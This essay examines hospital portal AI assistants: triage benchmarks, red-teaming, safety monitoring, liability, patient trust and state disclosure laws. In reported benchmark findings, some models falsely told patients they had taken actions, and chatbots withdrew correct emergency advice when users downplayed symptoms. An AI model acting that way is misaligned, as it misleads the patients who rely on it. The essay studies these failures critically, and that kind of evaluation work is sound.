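The researchers also supplied the facts. The test may have been harder than real use because in real life ChatGPT can ask follow-up questions and the user can answer them, but it may also have been easier because real users leave things out. In research covered by Science News's *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, chatbots identified medical problems with 95% accuracy in the lab but did worse than a Google search when volunteers wrote the prompts.

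Mount Sinai's team tested one product at one point in time, and newer models may do better. But *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a September benchmark that compared models' triage advice with physicians', still found similar mistakes. Even strong models recommended unnecessary care, missed needed care and changed their advice when irrelevant wording changed.

Patients who decide for themselves make mistakes too. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites Kopka and colleagues' finding that triage accuracy was moderate and variable among symptom checkers, language models and ordinary people. A fair test of a portal assistant would compare it with public chatbots and with patients who have no chatbot. The Mount Sinai researchers compared ChatGPT Health only with the physicians' consensus, so their 52% figure is a reason to worry about public chatbots but doesn't show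 that hospitals' own chatbots are better.

### Does seeing the chart prevent these errors?

The chart would help with the woman who has stomach pain, because it records the gallstones she may not think to mention. But hospitals are no longer the only ones that can offer an assistant with access to medical records. In July 2026 OpenAI announced a dedicated space for them in ChatGPT (CBS News, *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?*, 2026). In a poll by the health research organisation KFF, 41% of users said they had already uploaded personal medical information to a chatbot (The Gentle Light, *PatientGPT debuts at Hartford and may push health systems to improve care*). The portal's remaining advantage is that the patient doesn't have to upload anything or choose which documents matter.

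In one asthma case in Mount Sinai's test, ChatGPT Health listed early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised the patient to wait. A longer medical history would probably not have corrected that advice.

Models with access to records also make triage errors. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models that had the records of invented patients and 15 tools for tasks such as booking appointments and managing prescriptions. Another model played the patient in 1,200 scenarios. A panel of language models graded every conversation against 102 criteria, which the researchers had refined using clinicians' ratings.

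The models differed most in triage quality, where the weakest passed in 32% of conversations and the strongest in 88%. On clinical safety, which the panel scored separately, the leading models failed in only 1–3% of cases. Their failures included omitting crisis contacts in an emergency and not checking the results a tool returned. The weakest models failed often, and some told patients they had taken actions that they had not. A hospital that chooses a cheaper model could end up with a much less safe assistant.

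There are reasons for some caution about the grades. The panel's scores were within a point of clinicians' scores 79–93% of the time, at least as often as clinicians agreed with one another. But two people choosing scores at random on a five-point scale would be that close 52% of the time. All the researchers work for Amazon, which has its own health assistant. They also gave every model the same basic setup, while a hospital's product may add safeguards, such as the clinical flowcharts behind PatientGPT's questions.

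Reading the chart can't replace asking the patient questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 of them, the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking a history matched the final diagnosis.

### Handing the patient to staff

The hospitals' best argument for portal assistants is that some can connect a patient to care when they find a problem. Allon Bloch, the chief executive of K Health, says in the Miami Herald's *Hospitals Are Deploying AI Chatbots. Doctors Are Divided* that a patient using PatientGPT could see a doctor online in as little as 15 minutes, depending on demand. But Sutter Health's Emmie can only suggest that the patient book a visit.

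An assistant that can book appointments also has to recognise how soon the patient needs care. Vatanparvar and colleagues describe two hypothetical assistants given the same request. One books an appointment without asking how severe the symptoms are. The other asks first, notices a risk from the patient's medicines and arranges an urgent telehealth visit. Both use the booking software properly, so a test that checked only the bookings would give them the same score. In the benchmark, models often carried out administrative requests without any clinical screening. If the woman with stomach pain had asked for "something next week", an assistant that simply complied would have connected her with staff several days too late.

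Patients can also talk an assistant out of the right advice. *SIM-UT* (October 2026) tested triage chatbots built on ChatGPT, Claude and MedGemma, an open medical model, in more than 5,000 turns of simulated conversation in several languages. The chatbots at first correctly recognised emergencies such as vaginal bleeding during pregnancy and suspected meningitis in a child. When the simulated user played down the symptoms without adding new facts, the chatbots backed down in their next reply and ended the conversation without further action.

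Developers can fix this if they test for it. A chatbot version for use in Kenya initially kept to its recommendation in two of nine such scenarios. After the developers revised it, the ChatGPT and MedGemma versions both did so in all nine. Nine scenarios are too few to show that the problem is gone, but the improvement shows that it isn't inherent in the models.

PatientGPT stops answering questions only after it has recommended urgent or emergency care, so this rule doesn't protect patients earlier in the conversation. A patient who writes "it's probably nothing, I just ate too much" before the assistant has finished its questions could still get the wrong recommendation.

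Software could also alert a nurse when the model reports low confidence. In *ELICITED* (August 2026), a test that drew its cases from health records, GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 reported lower confidence when they severely under-triaged a patient, meaning they placed someone from the two most urgent levels of a five-level emergency scale in one of the two least urgent. Other models in the test did not show this pattern, so a hospital would have to check whether the signal works in its own model, both at the start and after each update.

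An assistant can also hand patients over to clinicians too readily. If it sent everyone to the emergency room, it would never underestimate how urgent a case was, but it would be useless and expensive. A hospital that publishes the share of emergencies its assistant missed should therefore also publish the share of minor problems it sent to a doctor, especially if the hospital earns money from those visits.

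### Hartford's tests of PatientGPT

Hartford HealthCare studied PatientGPT before its wider launch. In a red-teaming exercise, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail, the tool failed in 8.5% of high-risk scenarios, according to Palmer's report on the preprint. The errors included underestimating how urgent symptoms were, directing patients to the wrong place and making up details about them.

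The Gentle Light, an unsigned news summary, gives a lower high-risk failure rate for PatientGPT, about 5.9%, compared with roughly 52% for general models, which it describes as nearly 90% fewer high-risk errors. Palmer's 8.5% is the better figure to use because it comes from a named reporter's account of the preprint. The 5.9% could come from a revised version of the tool or from a second study, since Cheney reports that Hartford conducted two studies under an institutional review board, the committee that approves research on people.

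The two rates may not differ meaningfully. With 200 high-risk scenarios, 8.5% would be 17 failures and 5.9% would be about 12, and chance could easily produce that gap.

The comparison with general models is harder to accept. The 52% is the same as the share of emergencies that ChatGPT Health under-triaged in Mount Sinai's test. If Hartford borrowed that number, it is comparing failures on two different sets of scenarios, and the "90% fewer" figure means little. If Hartford instead tested general models on its own scenarios, the difference would be impressive, and publishing the scenarios would let others confirm it.

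Adam Rodman, the Beth Israel Deaconess internist, told Palmer that 8.5% is not abnormal for real red-teaming, and that a very low rate means "you're not red-teaming good enough." The rate does depend on how hard the testers try, so it can't be read as the share of ordinary conversations that go wrong. Hartford's study also did not specify what counted as a high-risk scenario, which matters because a failure rate of one in twelve would be tolerable for deliberately confusing stories but not for plain descriptions of a heart attack. Laurah Turner, an associate dean for AI at the University of Cincinnati College of Medicine, expects real patients to be messier than test cases and less likely to seek urgent help on their own.

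### What 400 clean conversations rule out

Hartford then ran the March pilot of nearly 400 conversations with patients, which revealed no apparent safety problems. Cheney quotes Hartford's Padmanabhan Premkumar as saying that the team analysed 200 patient interactions to test quality and safety. The 200 may be part of the 400 or come from a different study, and the larger number is more favourable to Hartford.

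Statisticians have a shortcut, called the rule of three, for judging a run with no failures:

1. Suppose that each conversation has the same chance *p* of a harmful error.
2. The chance that *n* conversations in a row contain no error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.
3. Find the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. For a long run, it is very close to 3 ÷ *n*.
4. With 95% confidence, the true rate is no higher than that.

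The pilot's 400 conversations make a harmful error rate above 0.75% (3 ÷ 400) unlikely, but they can't rule out a lower one. A rate of 0.75% is one harmful error in every 133 conversations. If a million invited adults had 330 conversations a day, that would mean two or three harmful errors daily.

| Clean conversations | Highest error rate they leave plausible |
|---|---|
| 133 | 2.3%, or 1 in 44 |
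| 200 | 1.5%, or 1 in 67 |
| 400 | 0.75%, or 1 in 133 |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

The first row matters because only about a third of the conversations in Hartford's early testing concerned the patient's own symptoms. If the pilot had the same mix, under-triage was possible in about 133 of its conversations. Most of those patients would not have been seriously ill, and if one in 20 had an emergency, PatientGPT handled about seven emergencies. The shortcut is inaccurate for such small numbers, but by the exact formula, seven successes in a row are compatible with missing as many as 35% of emergencies.

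The calculation also assumes that the reviewers noticed every error and that later patients resemble those in the pilot, but neither is certain. Hartford began with a limited group of adults, and later users may be sicker or less comfortable with the portal.

Ran Shaul, K Health's co-founder, expects some problems in the wider launch, but he told Palmer that they would be "very limited, and we will pick them up quite quickly." Turner pointed out that hospitals can't find all the failure points without using the tool, but don't want to use it until they know it won't do harm. Recruiting more patients is a slow way to test emergencies, since most patients don't have one. Testing the assistant on a large published set of realistic emergency scenarios, including patients who play down their symptoms, would be faster.

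### Monitoring after launch

At about 20 conversations a day, the clinicians who sample PatientGPT's conversations would need 150 days to read 3,000, the number needed to rule out a rate of one harmful error per thousand conversations. If that were the rate and patients had 330 conversations a day, about 50 harmful errors would occur in that time, and the clinicians would probably have read about three of them.

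Most of the safety monitoring therefore depends on the AI agent that reviews every conversation. It can do this within minutes, which would be expensive for a team of nurses. It is less clear whether the agent catches under-triage. The danger often comes from a question the assistant never asked, and Fox and colleagues found that AI judges had much more trouble with missing facts than with wrong ones. Hartford could measure how well the agent catches under-triage by planting unsafe conversations among the real ones and counting how many it flags.

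Turner asked Palmer what happens when something goes wrong in one of the unreviewed conversations, how the hospital would learn about an under-triaged patient whom the agent never flagged, and whether patients could report such a case. A transcript alone may not reveal the error. If the woman with stomach pain agrees that the injection is probably the cause and thanks the assistant, the conversation looks successful.

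The hospital has its patients' records, so it could search for people who asked the assistant about symptoms, were advised to wait, and then arrived in an emergency department within a few days. A clinician could read just those conversations. The search would miss people who went to another health system, but it would focus the review on conversations where mistakes are most likely. OpenAI would find this much harder because it doesn't normally learn which users end up in hospital. Hartford's published descriptions of its monitoring don't include such a search.

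Trevor Berceau, a director of research and development at Epic, told Newsweek, in a story carried by the Miami Herald, that the company runs automated tests of Emmie daily, which lets it notice if the model's accuracy drifts. Daily testing is a good defence against an update that breaks something, but it can only find problems that somebody thought to test for. Sutter Health also asks patients to rate Emmie's answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. These ratings can reveal confusing answers, but a patient who has been wrongly reassured has every reason to give a thumbs-up.

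In Atlantic Health's launch announcement (2026), Shaul said PatientGPT was live at several health systems by August 2026. The announcement includes no error rates.

### A trial with a doctor watching every chat

Small studies allow much closer supervision. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested Google's AMIE, which takes medical histories and runs on Gemini 2.5 models. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults at a Beth Israel Deaconess primary care practice in Boston typed their symptoms into AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE asked questions and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor, who received the transcript and a summary.

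A physician watched each of AMIE's chats with patients live through a shared screen, with instructions to interrupt if they were concerned that the patient might harm themselves or someone else, if the chat caused serious distress or could lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. No supervisor had to interrupt. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, based on a review of patients' charts eight weeks later. Evaluators who did not know who had written each treatment plan found no significant difference in safety between AMIE's plans and the clinicians', but they rated the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective.

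This is better evidence than simulated conversations, because the patients were real and the researchers followed up on what was wrong with them. But it provides very little evidence about under-triage, because the clinic's own staff had already screened out anyone who needed emergency care. The researchers also excluded patients who were known to be pregnant, came with mental health complaints, or could use only a phone. Even for the patients they included, an interruption rate of up to 3% is still plausible after 100 chats without one.

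The AI may also have made minor errors even though no supervisor interrupted a chat, because the supervisors spoke with patients straight afterwards and corrected any mistakes or hallucinations they had noticed. Every patient then had an appointment with a clinician within days. The study shows that a conversational AI can work safely between a human triage step and a human visit, but a portal assistant that takes questions from anyone at any hour may have neither.

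### Who answers for a wrong answer

The hospital is the most obvious target for a lawsuit because it has a duty of care towards its patients and has put its own name on the assistant. Girish Nadkarni of Mount Sinai told Palmer that the risks for a health system are "much higher" than for an AI company. The hospital may be able to recover some of the cost from the vendor, depending on their contract, and a patient might also sue the vendor directly.

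Winning a negligence suit would still be difficult. The patient generally has to show that the care fell below an accepted standard and that this caused the harm, and there is no settled standard yet for what a careful hospital's chatbot should do. Suppose the woman with stomach pain waits two days on an assistant's advice and turns out to have pancreatitis. She would have to establish what the assistant told her, persuade a court that a careful hospital's assistant would have asked how bad the pain was, and show that earlier treatment would have helped.

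It could also be hard to establish what an assistant told a patient. Sutter does not keep Emmie's chats in the legal medical record, although it may store them elsewhere. Hartford told the Hartford Courant that PatientGPT conversations get the same audit protections as electronic medical records, which would make it easier to reconstruct what happened.

Disclaimers would not necessarily protect the hospital. Sutter's page warns that Emmie can make mistakes and advises patients to talk to their provider before making decisions that could affect their health. A court might consider that warning when deciding whether a patient acted reasonably, but the warning does not waive the patient's right to sue, and even a signed waiver may be unenforceable. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), the California Supreme Court refused to enforce a form on which a hospital's patients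 gave up their right to sue for negligence.

The disclaimers matter more for federal device regulation. US law defines a medical device partly by whether it is intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease. Sutter says Emmie is not meant for diagnosing a disease, or for curing, mitigating, treating or preventing one. The disclaimer follows the legal definition almost word for word, apparently to keep Emmie outside it.

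When deciding whether software is a medical device, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can consider how a company advertises it and what it is built to do, not just its label. The 21st Century Cures Act exempts some software that advises health professionals, provided they can review the basis for its recommendations themselves. That exemption does not cover software that advises patients, but the FDA can choose not to enforce device rules for software it considers low-risk.

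Explaining what lipase is would probably be low risk. Asking a patient about her pain and then choosing between an emergency room and a later appointment is much closer to what the law regulates. Hartford says that PatientGPT does not diagnose, prescribe or "operate autonomously", and that it refers patients to clinicians whenever ambiguity or risk persists. Yet clinicians do not see most conversations, and Atlantic Health advertises that its version helps patients understand the most appropriate level of care, which can influence whether they get treatment even if the tool never names a disease.

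Suchi Saria, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, told Newsweek that any tool that influences patients' decisions should meet the same standard as other clinical tools. Hospitals may respond to that pressure by making their assistants more cautious, but caution has a drawback. If Emmie tells the woman with stomach pain only that it can't give personalised advice, she can upload her records to ChatGPT and ask there.

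## Patients' trust and whether to tell them about AI

The woman with stomach pain can ask her doctor, the hospital's assistant or ChatGPT, and her choice depends partly on which of them she trusts. Trust is the willingness to depend on someone or something that could let you down. *Artificial intelligence and the ongoing need for empathy, compassion and trust* traces patients' trust in doctors and nurses to the beliefs that these clinicians have the right skills and want to help. Patients who believe both accept the risk that remains. A patient using a portal assistant may not know whether software can want to help, and may be relying on the motives of the hospital that chose it.

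Surveys often mix trust up with other things.

| What researchers might measure | The question it answers | In the constructed case |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the tool | Will she act on what it tells her? | She reads that the pain is probably the injection and goes to bed |
| Trustworthiness | Does the tool deserve that? | It never asked how bad the pain was |
| Satisfaction with the text | Did she like the reply? | She found it clear and kind |
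| Trust in the doctor or hospital | Will she depend on the people behind the tool? | She assumes her doctor would have called if it were serious |

Higher trust is good only when the tool is trustworthy, because a patient could give it high marks on every survey question and still be in danger.

### Can readers tell who wrote a reply?

In 2023, Nov and colleagues asked a representative US sample of 392 people whether clinicians or GPT-3.5 had written replies based on ten real exchanges between patients and clinicians. Hu and colleagues report that participants were right about 65% of the time. If each source wrote half the replies, a person could get that score by recognising three in ten and guessing the rest.

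Two smaller studies in the same review tested GPT-4. In Yan and colleagues' study, five patient advisers could not tell AI replies from human ones for 76% of messages. In Robinson and colleagues' study of questions about an enlarged prostate, five volunteers correctly identified whether AI or a human wrote the reply 59% of the time. Models have improved since, though readers have also had more practice spotting AI text. It is safest to assume that patients won't know AI wrote part of a reply unless someone tells them.

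Nov's participants trusted chatbots slightly on average, and less as the task became more complex. This suggests that patients who are happy to ask an assistant about a refill may trust it less when they ask about three days of stomach pain.

Robinson's volunteers preferred the chatbots' answers, but gave higher empathy scores to answers labelled as human. Hu and colleagues do not specify in their summary whether the researchers attached those labels or the volunteers guessed them. If the volunteers guessed, a reply's warmth may have led them to think a person wrote it, rather than the label raising the empathy score. With five raters, the result is weak evidence in either case.

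### What a label does to the rating

Cavalier and colleagues separated the effect of a reply's text from the effect of its label by assigning the labels at random. Between October and December 2023, members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University's health system read three invented exchanges: a refill request, a question about a side effect, and a scan that might show cancer. Each reply was written by either physicians or GPT-3.5, and was labeled as written by a human, labeled as written by AI, or left unlabeled, so some labels were false.

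The text mattered more. Readers were satisfied with 85% of the AI's replies and 76% of the physicians', and the AI's largest lead, 0.43 points out of 5, was on how cared for they felt. The label moved satisfaction much less:

| Label on the reply | Readers satisfied |
|---|---|
| Human author | 82% |
| No label | 81% |
| AI author | 78% |

On the five-point scale, an AI label lowered ratings by 0.13 points compared with a human label and by 0.09 compared with no label. A hospital can't honestly put a human label on an AI reply, so the fair comparison is between an AI reply labelled as AI and a physician's reply labelled as a physician's. If the effects of text and label simply add up, the AI reply would still score about 0.17 points higher. Cavalier and colleagues found no sign that the effects don't add up, but they note that their sample may have been too small to detect one.

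The AI label lowered readers' ratings by about the same amount for a reply about a refill as for one about a possible cancer. Nov found that trust fell as tasks got harder, but the two results don't necessarily conflict, because Nov's participants rated their trust in chatbots and the Duke readers rated a finished reply. A person can doubt that a chatbot should discuss cancer and still like the reply it wrote.

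Of the committee members invited, 58% took part, and they were older and better educated than those who did not reply. They were also reading about somebody else's scan, and patients who learn that software drafted the news of their own tumour may mind by much more than 0.13 points.

### Doctors who mention AI in their advertising

A patient could like a reply and still think less of the doctor who sent it. In January 2025, for *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025) showed 1,276 US adults an invented advertisement for a family doctor. One group saw an advertisement that did not mention AI, and the other three saw one stating that the doctor used AI for administration, diagnosis or treatment. Participants rated the doctor on a scale from 1 to 5.

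| Rating of the doctor | No mention of AI | AI for administration | AI for diagnosis | AI for treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 3.85 | 3.71 | 3.66 | 3.58 |
| Trustworthiness | 3.88 | 3.66 | 3.62 | 3.61 |
| Empathy | 4.00 | 3.80 | 3.82 | 3.72 |
| Willingness to book | 3.61 | 3.32 | 3.16 | 3.15 |

Mentioning AI in the advertisement lowered every rating, whichever use of AI it described. The effects were small. A person who saw the plain advertisement would rate the doctor as more trustworthy than a person who saw the one about treatment about 59% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. The drop was nearly as large for paperwork as for treatment, and the differences between the three kinds of use could be due to chance, so people seem to have reacted more to the mention of AI than to the risk of the particular use.

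An advertisement is a poor model of a portal message because the doctor is a stranger and viewers may wonder why the advertisement mentions AI. In the focus groups of *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, most participants expected that learning of AI use would not change their opinion of their own provider. Some took it as a sign that the doctor was keeping up to date, and those who had known their physician for years based their trust on that relationship.

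People are not very good at predicting their own reactions, so the focus group findings don't invalidate the experiment's. Both could be right if a long relationship protects a doctor from losing patients' trust, while a new patient has only the AI label to judge by. Disclosure would then be harder on doctors taking on new patients and on large clinics where the person answering a message has never met the sender. This explanation would also fit *Exploring Primary Care Patients’ Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a review in which patients described how a physician's body language helped them feel supported, since a portal message has no body language.

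### What the public polls measure

Most polls ask about public chatbots. In a KFF (2026) survey of 1,343 adults from 24 February to 2 March, 32% had asked an AI tool for health information or advice in the past year. Among those who had used AI for physical health, 69% trusted it a great deal or a fair amount to give reliable health information, compared with 18% of those who had not.

Patients in the Boston trial of Google's AMIE trusted AI more after using it. KFF's poll can't show whether using AI builds trust, because people who already trusted chatbots were presumably more likely to try one. Across KFF's two groups combined, about a third of all adults trust AI for health information. A hospital that surveys only the people who use its assistant should expect a much higher share.

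Most adults (77%) were worried about privacy, including 65% of those who had entered their own medical information into an AI tool. Since that group is 13% of all adults, about one adult in twelve has entered medical information and is worried about privacy. Stated worry therefore predicts behavior poorly, just as clinicians' stated trust poorly predicted how carefully they checked. Most of these users (65%) gave speed as a major reason for asking AI, and 28% gave as a major reason that a test result had arrived before they could discuss it with a provider, which is the gap that portal assistants are meant to fill.

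In a newer poll of 2,480 adults in May, KFF (2026) found that 29% use AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. The 32% in the earlier poll covered any use in a year, so use has not fallen. In the newer poll, 56% were confident that they could tell true from false in health information from a chatbot, compared with 80% for information from a doctor. Many people thus depend on their doctor's name as a sign that a message is reliable, so it matters whether a message under that name came from the doctor.

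### The dilemma over telling patients

Hospitals that use reply drafts have to reconcile three claims, each of which sounds reasonable:

1. Patients have a claim to know that AI helped to write what they read.
2. Knowing it lowers their opinion of the reply.
3. A draft that a clinician has reviewed is the clinician's own message.

If a clinician's review makes an AI draft the clinician's own message, the hospital has nothing to disclose and can keep the higher ratings it gets when patients aren't told about AI. Otherwise, it is protecting those ratings by withholding information patients are entitled to.

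Cavalier and colleagues argue that the source of medical information is relevant to a patient's care, and that clinicians, who already hold most of the power in the relationship, should not add to it by hiding how they work. They cite the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (2022), a non-binding document under which people should know about an automated system even when it is only one input to a decision. In their study, readers rated unlabelled replies much like replies labelled as human-written, probably because they assumed that a person had written them. If so, a hospital that leaves out the label benefits from a mistaken belief that it could easily correct.

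Telling patients could also make them safer, because clinicians miss many of the errors in drafts and the patient is the last person who can catch one. The woman with stomach pain may assume that her doctor remembered her gallstones, but if she knows that software drafted the reply from her latest clinic note, she has a reason to ask.

Arguing against disclosure, the bioethicist Blumenthal-Barby, cited by Cavalier and colleagues, says that a bare notice means little to patients, while a full account of how the system works and its risks may overwhelm people who trust their clinician to choose sensible tools. Doctors have also long sent replies built from stored phrases, or signed letters that a nurse drafted, without labelling them, so anyone who wants AI labelled has to explain what makes it different.

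A doctor picks a stored phrase because it fits the patient, whereas an AI draft includes some points and leaves out others before the doctor has formed a view. A nurse who drafts a letter also decides what to cover, but has training and a licence, and can phone the patient to ask about symptoms. These differences seem large enough to justify telling patients when AI drafted a reply, though perhaps not when the reply only confirms a refill.

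Ratings fall when replies are labeled as AI, but 78% of readers in the Duke experiment were still satisfied with them. Cavalier and colleagues conclude that the possible loss of satisfaction should not stop hospitals from disclosing. That seems right for satisfaction, but a more serious objection is that patients might discount correct advice. If a draft tells a patient to go to the emergency room and she ignores it because a computer wrote it, the label has harmed her. Neither the Duke experiment nor the advertisement study measured whether people would follow the advice.

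Some loss of trust may be appropriate if patients now trust drafted replies more than they should. But a useful warning would make people more careful with risky messages than with routine ones, and neither experiment found this effect. A label on every message could lead patients to doubt all of them slightly, or to stop noticing the label.

The best argument that a reviewed draft belongs to the clinician is that the clinician is responsible for it. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) explains that physicians may use AI but must still treat patients according to the standard of care. A doctor who sends a harmful draft can't blame the software, just as a judge who signs an opinion can't blame the clerk who drafted it. Many patients may care more about having a named person who answers for the advice than about knowing who typed it.

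But patients also take a doctor's message as evidence that the doctor thought about their problem. This can be true even when the message began as an AI draft, for example if the doctor had already decided to ask the patient to come in and used the draft only for its polite opening. In the Boston experiment, however, the replies that oncologists edited stayed close to the model's drafts. Clinicians become responsible for a draft when they send it, even if they haven't applied their own judgement to the problem.

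Whether a reviewed draft is the clinician's own message depends on how carefully the clinician reviewed it. Because patients can't see that, and a label lowers satisfaction only slightly, telling them about the AI is the better default. Hospitals could do so with a general notice, like UW Health's, or with a label on each message, like UC San Diego's. Cavalier and colleagues also consider letting each patient choose whether to be told, which they find ethically reasonable but hard to carry out. A portal could at least store the choice as a setting, as it does for appointment reminders, though patients would have to hear about the AI to make the choice.

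### California's AB 3030

California has answered the question in law, and mostly the other way. Since 1 January 2025, Assembly Bill 3030 has applied to health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to produce written or verbal messages to patients about their health. Under the California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024), each message needs a disclaimer that generative AI produced it and clear instructions for reaching a human. The place of the disclaimer depends on the medium:

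- Letters, emails and similar messages must carry it prominently at the beginning.
- Online chats must display it throughout.
- Audio messages must include it in speech at the start and the end.
- Videos must display it throughout.

The law does not cover scheduling, billing and other clerical messages, or any message that a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed". The exemption for reviewed messages most clearly applies to reply drafts.

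An earlier version of the bill (2024) covered tools that generate responses for health care providers to use in communicating with patients, and it required a disclaimer on those communications. By August 2024 legislators had exempted reviewed messages, a change the Medical Board of California (2024) listed among the recent amendments.

| Message to a patient in California | Disclaimer required? |
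|---|---|
| Reply draft that a doctor or nurse has read and reviewed | No |
| Drafted comment on a test result that a doctor has read and reviewed | No |
| Reply draft about symptoms that only a medical assistant has checked | Apparently yes, because the state does not license medical assistants |
| Portal assistant's explanation of a test result | Yes, throughout the chat |
| Portal assistant's answer about a bill | No |

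A good argument for the exemption is that it encourages review, since a clinic can avoid the disclaimer by having a clinician read its messages. It also keeps the disclaimer off thousands of messages that a professional has checked, so a patient in California who sees one can infer that probably no clinician has read the message.

The exemption's weakness is that AB 3030 does not define "read and reviewed". It sets no minimum time and does not require clinicians to record what they checked. A post on LexBlog describes a concern that the exemption could give patients a false sense of security, and advises health systems to make sure review does not become a formality. A doctor who skims and sends the draft to the woman with stomach pain would probably claim the exemption in good faith, and she would have no way to question it. Hospitals can go further than AB 3030 now requires, as UC San Diego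 did with its 2023 label.

Violations by a doctor go to the state medical boards, and violations by a hospital or clinic go through the state's existing licensing rules.

Two later California laws limit what an assistant may do, with or without a disclaimer. AB 489, in force since January 2026, prohibits AI from using titles, letters after a name or phrases that imply a medical licence (Hooper Lundy, *California’s AB 489 Signed into Law, Targeting AI Misrepresentation*). An assistant could therefore be called "Emmie" but not "Dr Emmie".

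AB 1979, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, goes further. GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026) reproduces the text, which prohibits hospitals and clinics from using AI to independently perform any clinical function that requires a licence. The law exempts communication that does not involve professional judgement, such as helping patients find information when they ask. Telling the woman where to find her lipase result is clearly allowed. Deciding whether her pain can wait until Thursday looks like professional judgement, and if it is, an assistant could not lawfully decide alone, even with a disclaimer. The law also brings businesses that offer health care chatbots to consumers under the state's medical privacy act, which addresses the worry that most of KFF's respondents shared. The Medical Board listed Epic among the opponents of the July version.

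### Texas and other states

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, in effect since September 2025, requires practitioners who use AI for diagnostic purposes, including treatment recommendations based on the patient's record, to tell patients about the AI even though they must also review the records it creates. The act does not mention message drafts, but a draft that attributes the woman's pain to her injection and suggests smaller meals comes close to a diagnosis and a treatment recommendation, unlike one that confirms a refill.

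A broader Texas law, HB 149, took effect in January 2026. The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025) requires providers who use AI "in relation to health care service or treatment" to give a plain-language notice no later than the day the service begins, except in an emergency. The notice can be a link to a web page, and providers must give it even if the use of AI is obvious. The law has no exemption for messages that a clinician has reviewed.

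It is unclear whether HB 149 covers reply drafts, because the notice must tell patients that they are "interacting with" an AI system. A patient who types questions to Emmie is clearly doing so, but one who reads her doctor's edited reply may not be. The Texas Medical Association's *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws* describes the duty as covering care in which the patient interacts with an AI system, and the law firm Reed Smith calls the wording clunky. A clinic could settle the matter by adding one sentence to the forms that patients already sign. It has little reason to risk leaving the notice out, since a violation that it fails to correct within 60 days of the attorney general's notice can cost $10,000 or more.

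A sentence about AI in a signed form would satisfy the law but might not inform patients, since someone who signed in January is unlikely to remember it when a reply arrives in October. California's rule puts the notice where the patient will see it but exempts messages that a clinician has reviewed. The Texas rule may cover those messages, but few people will read the notice.

Most other states have not gone this far for portal messages. Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026) counted 33 new health AI laws in 22 states in the first half of 2026. Louisiana and Rhode Island now require providers to tell patients when AI records or documents a visit, which covers AI scribes. Colorado rewrote its general AI law in May and exempted most of what HIPAA-covered providers do. Mental health has the strictest rules. Maine's law of April 2026 bars mental health professionals from using AI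 to make therapeutic communications, according to Holland & Knight (2026). A therapist there should therefore be wary of a drafted reply to a distressed client, even after careful review.

### Wording the notice

Cavalier and colleagues also asked their respondents to rank five ways of disclosing AI, and 893 did. The shortest was the most popular, with a third ranking it first: "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools." Duke began to adopt this wording.

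Patients may like this line partly because it tells them so little. It doesn't mention AI, and "automated tools" could mean a spellchecker. It says the doctor wrote the message, which is false if the doctor sent the draft unchanged. The researchers wrote all five versions to make patients comfortable, and the ranking measured comfort, not whether readers understood what the software did. The earlier experiment with labels used a blunter statement, so its satisfaction figures don't apply to this wording.

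UC San Diego's disclosure line, which mentioned both the software and the doctor's review, was more exact. But it appeared by default, so a doctor who deleted the whole draft and typed a new answer would have had to remember to remove the line too. In Groningen, physicians discarded nearly all of the draft in more than half of the replies that started from one, so a default label could often be wrong. The EHR stores both the draft and the sent reply, so it could add the line only when a meaningful share of the draft remains.

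A notice could also give the patient something to do. For the woman with stomach pain, it might read: "AI helped draft this reply from your last clinic note. Dr. T. reviewed it. If we have missed something in your history, or the pain gets worse, call this number." This is longer than the line Duke's patients preferred, and some patients would skip it. But it tells her that the model used her last clinic note, which doesn't mention her gallstones, so she could call to point that out.

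## Care coordination: preparing, routing and following up

Care coordination means that the right person gets the right information in time and acts on it. For example, when a woman with stomach pain phones the clinic about her gallstones, the call helps only if the person who answers tells her doctor and the doctor does something about it.

Faster messaging and easier scheduling can contribute to care coordination but are not the same thing. A clinic can reply within ten minutes but leave a patient's question unresolved by telling her to ask another department. A portal can book her a visit, but the doctor may still not know why she is coming.

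Coordination has several steps, and a tool can improve one without touching the rest.

| Step | What has to happen | A failure in the constructed case |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering | The care team gets the facts it needs | Nobody learns how bad the pain is |
| Routing | The problem reaches someone who can deal with it | Her message waits among the refill requests |
| Preparing | Patient and clinician know what the visit is for | She forgets to mention the injection |
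| Handing over | One clinician passes the facts and the responsibility to another | An emergency room scans her and her doctor never hears of it |
| Following up | Someone checks that the plan happened and worked | Nobody notices that she skipped the repeat blood test |

### Gathering the facts

Patients can miss out on a treatment because their message left out a fact. Liu and colleagues give the example of people who ask for the COVID-19 drug nirmatrelvir-ritonavir without saying when their symptoms began. Patients need to start the drug within five days of the first symptoms, so one extra round of messages can use up much of that time.

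Vanderbilt's message assistant addresses this step most directly by asking patients a few questions before they send a message. Vanderbilt Health planned to extend the tool gradually from its first clinic and eventually make it the default way to write a message. Vanderbilt does not appear to have published results since the launch in April 2026, so the best evidence is still the 2024 study behind the tool, in which physicians rated follow-up questions to seven real messages.

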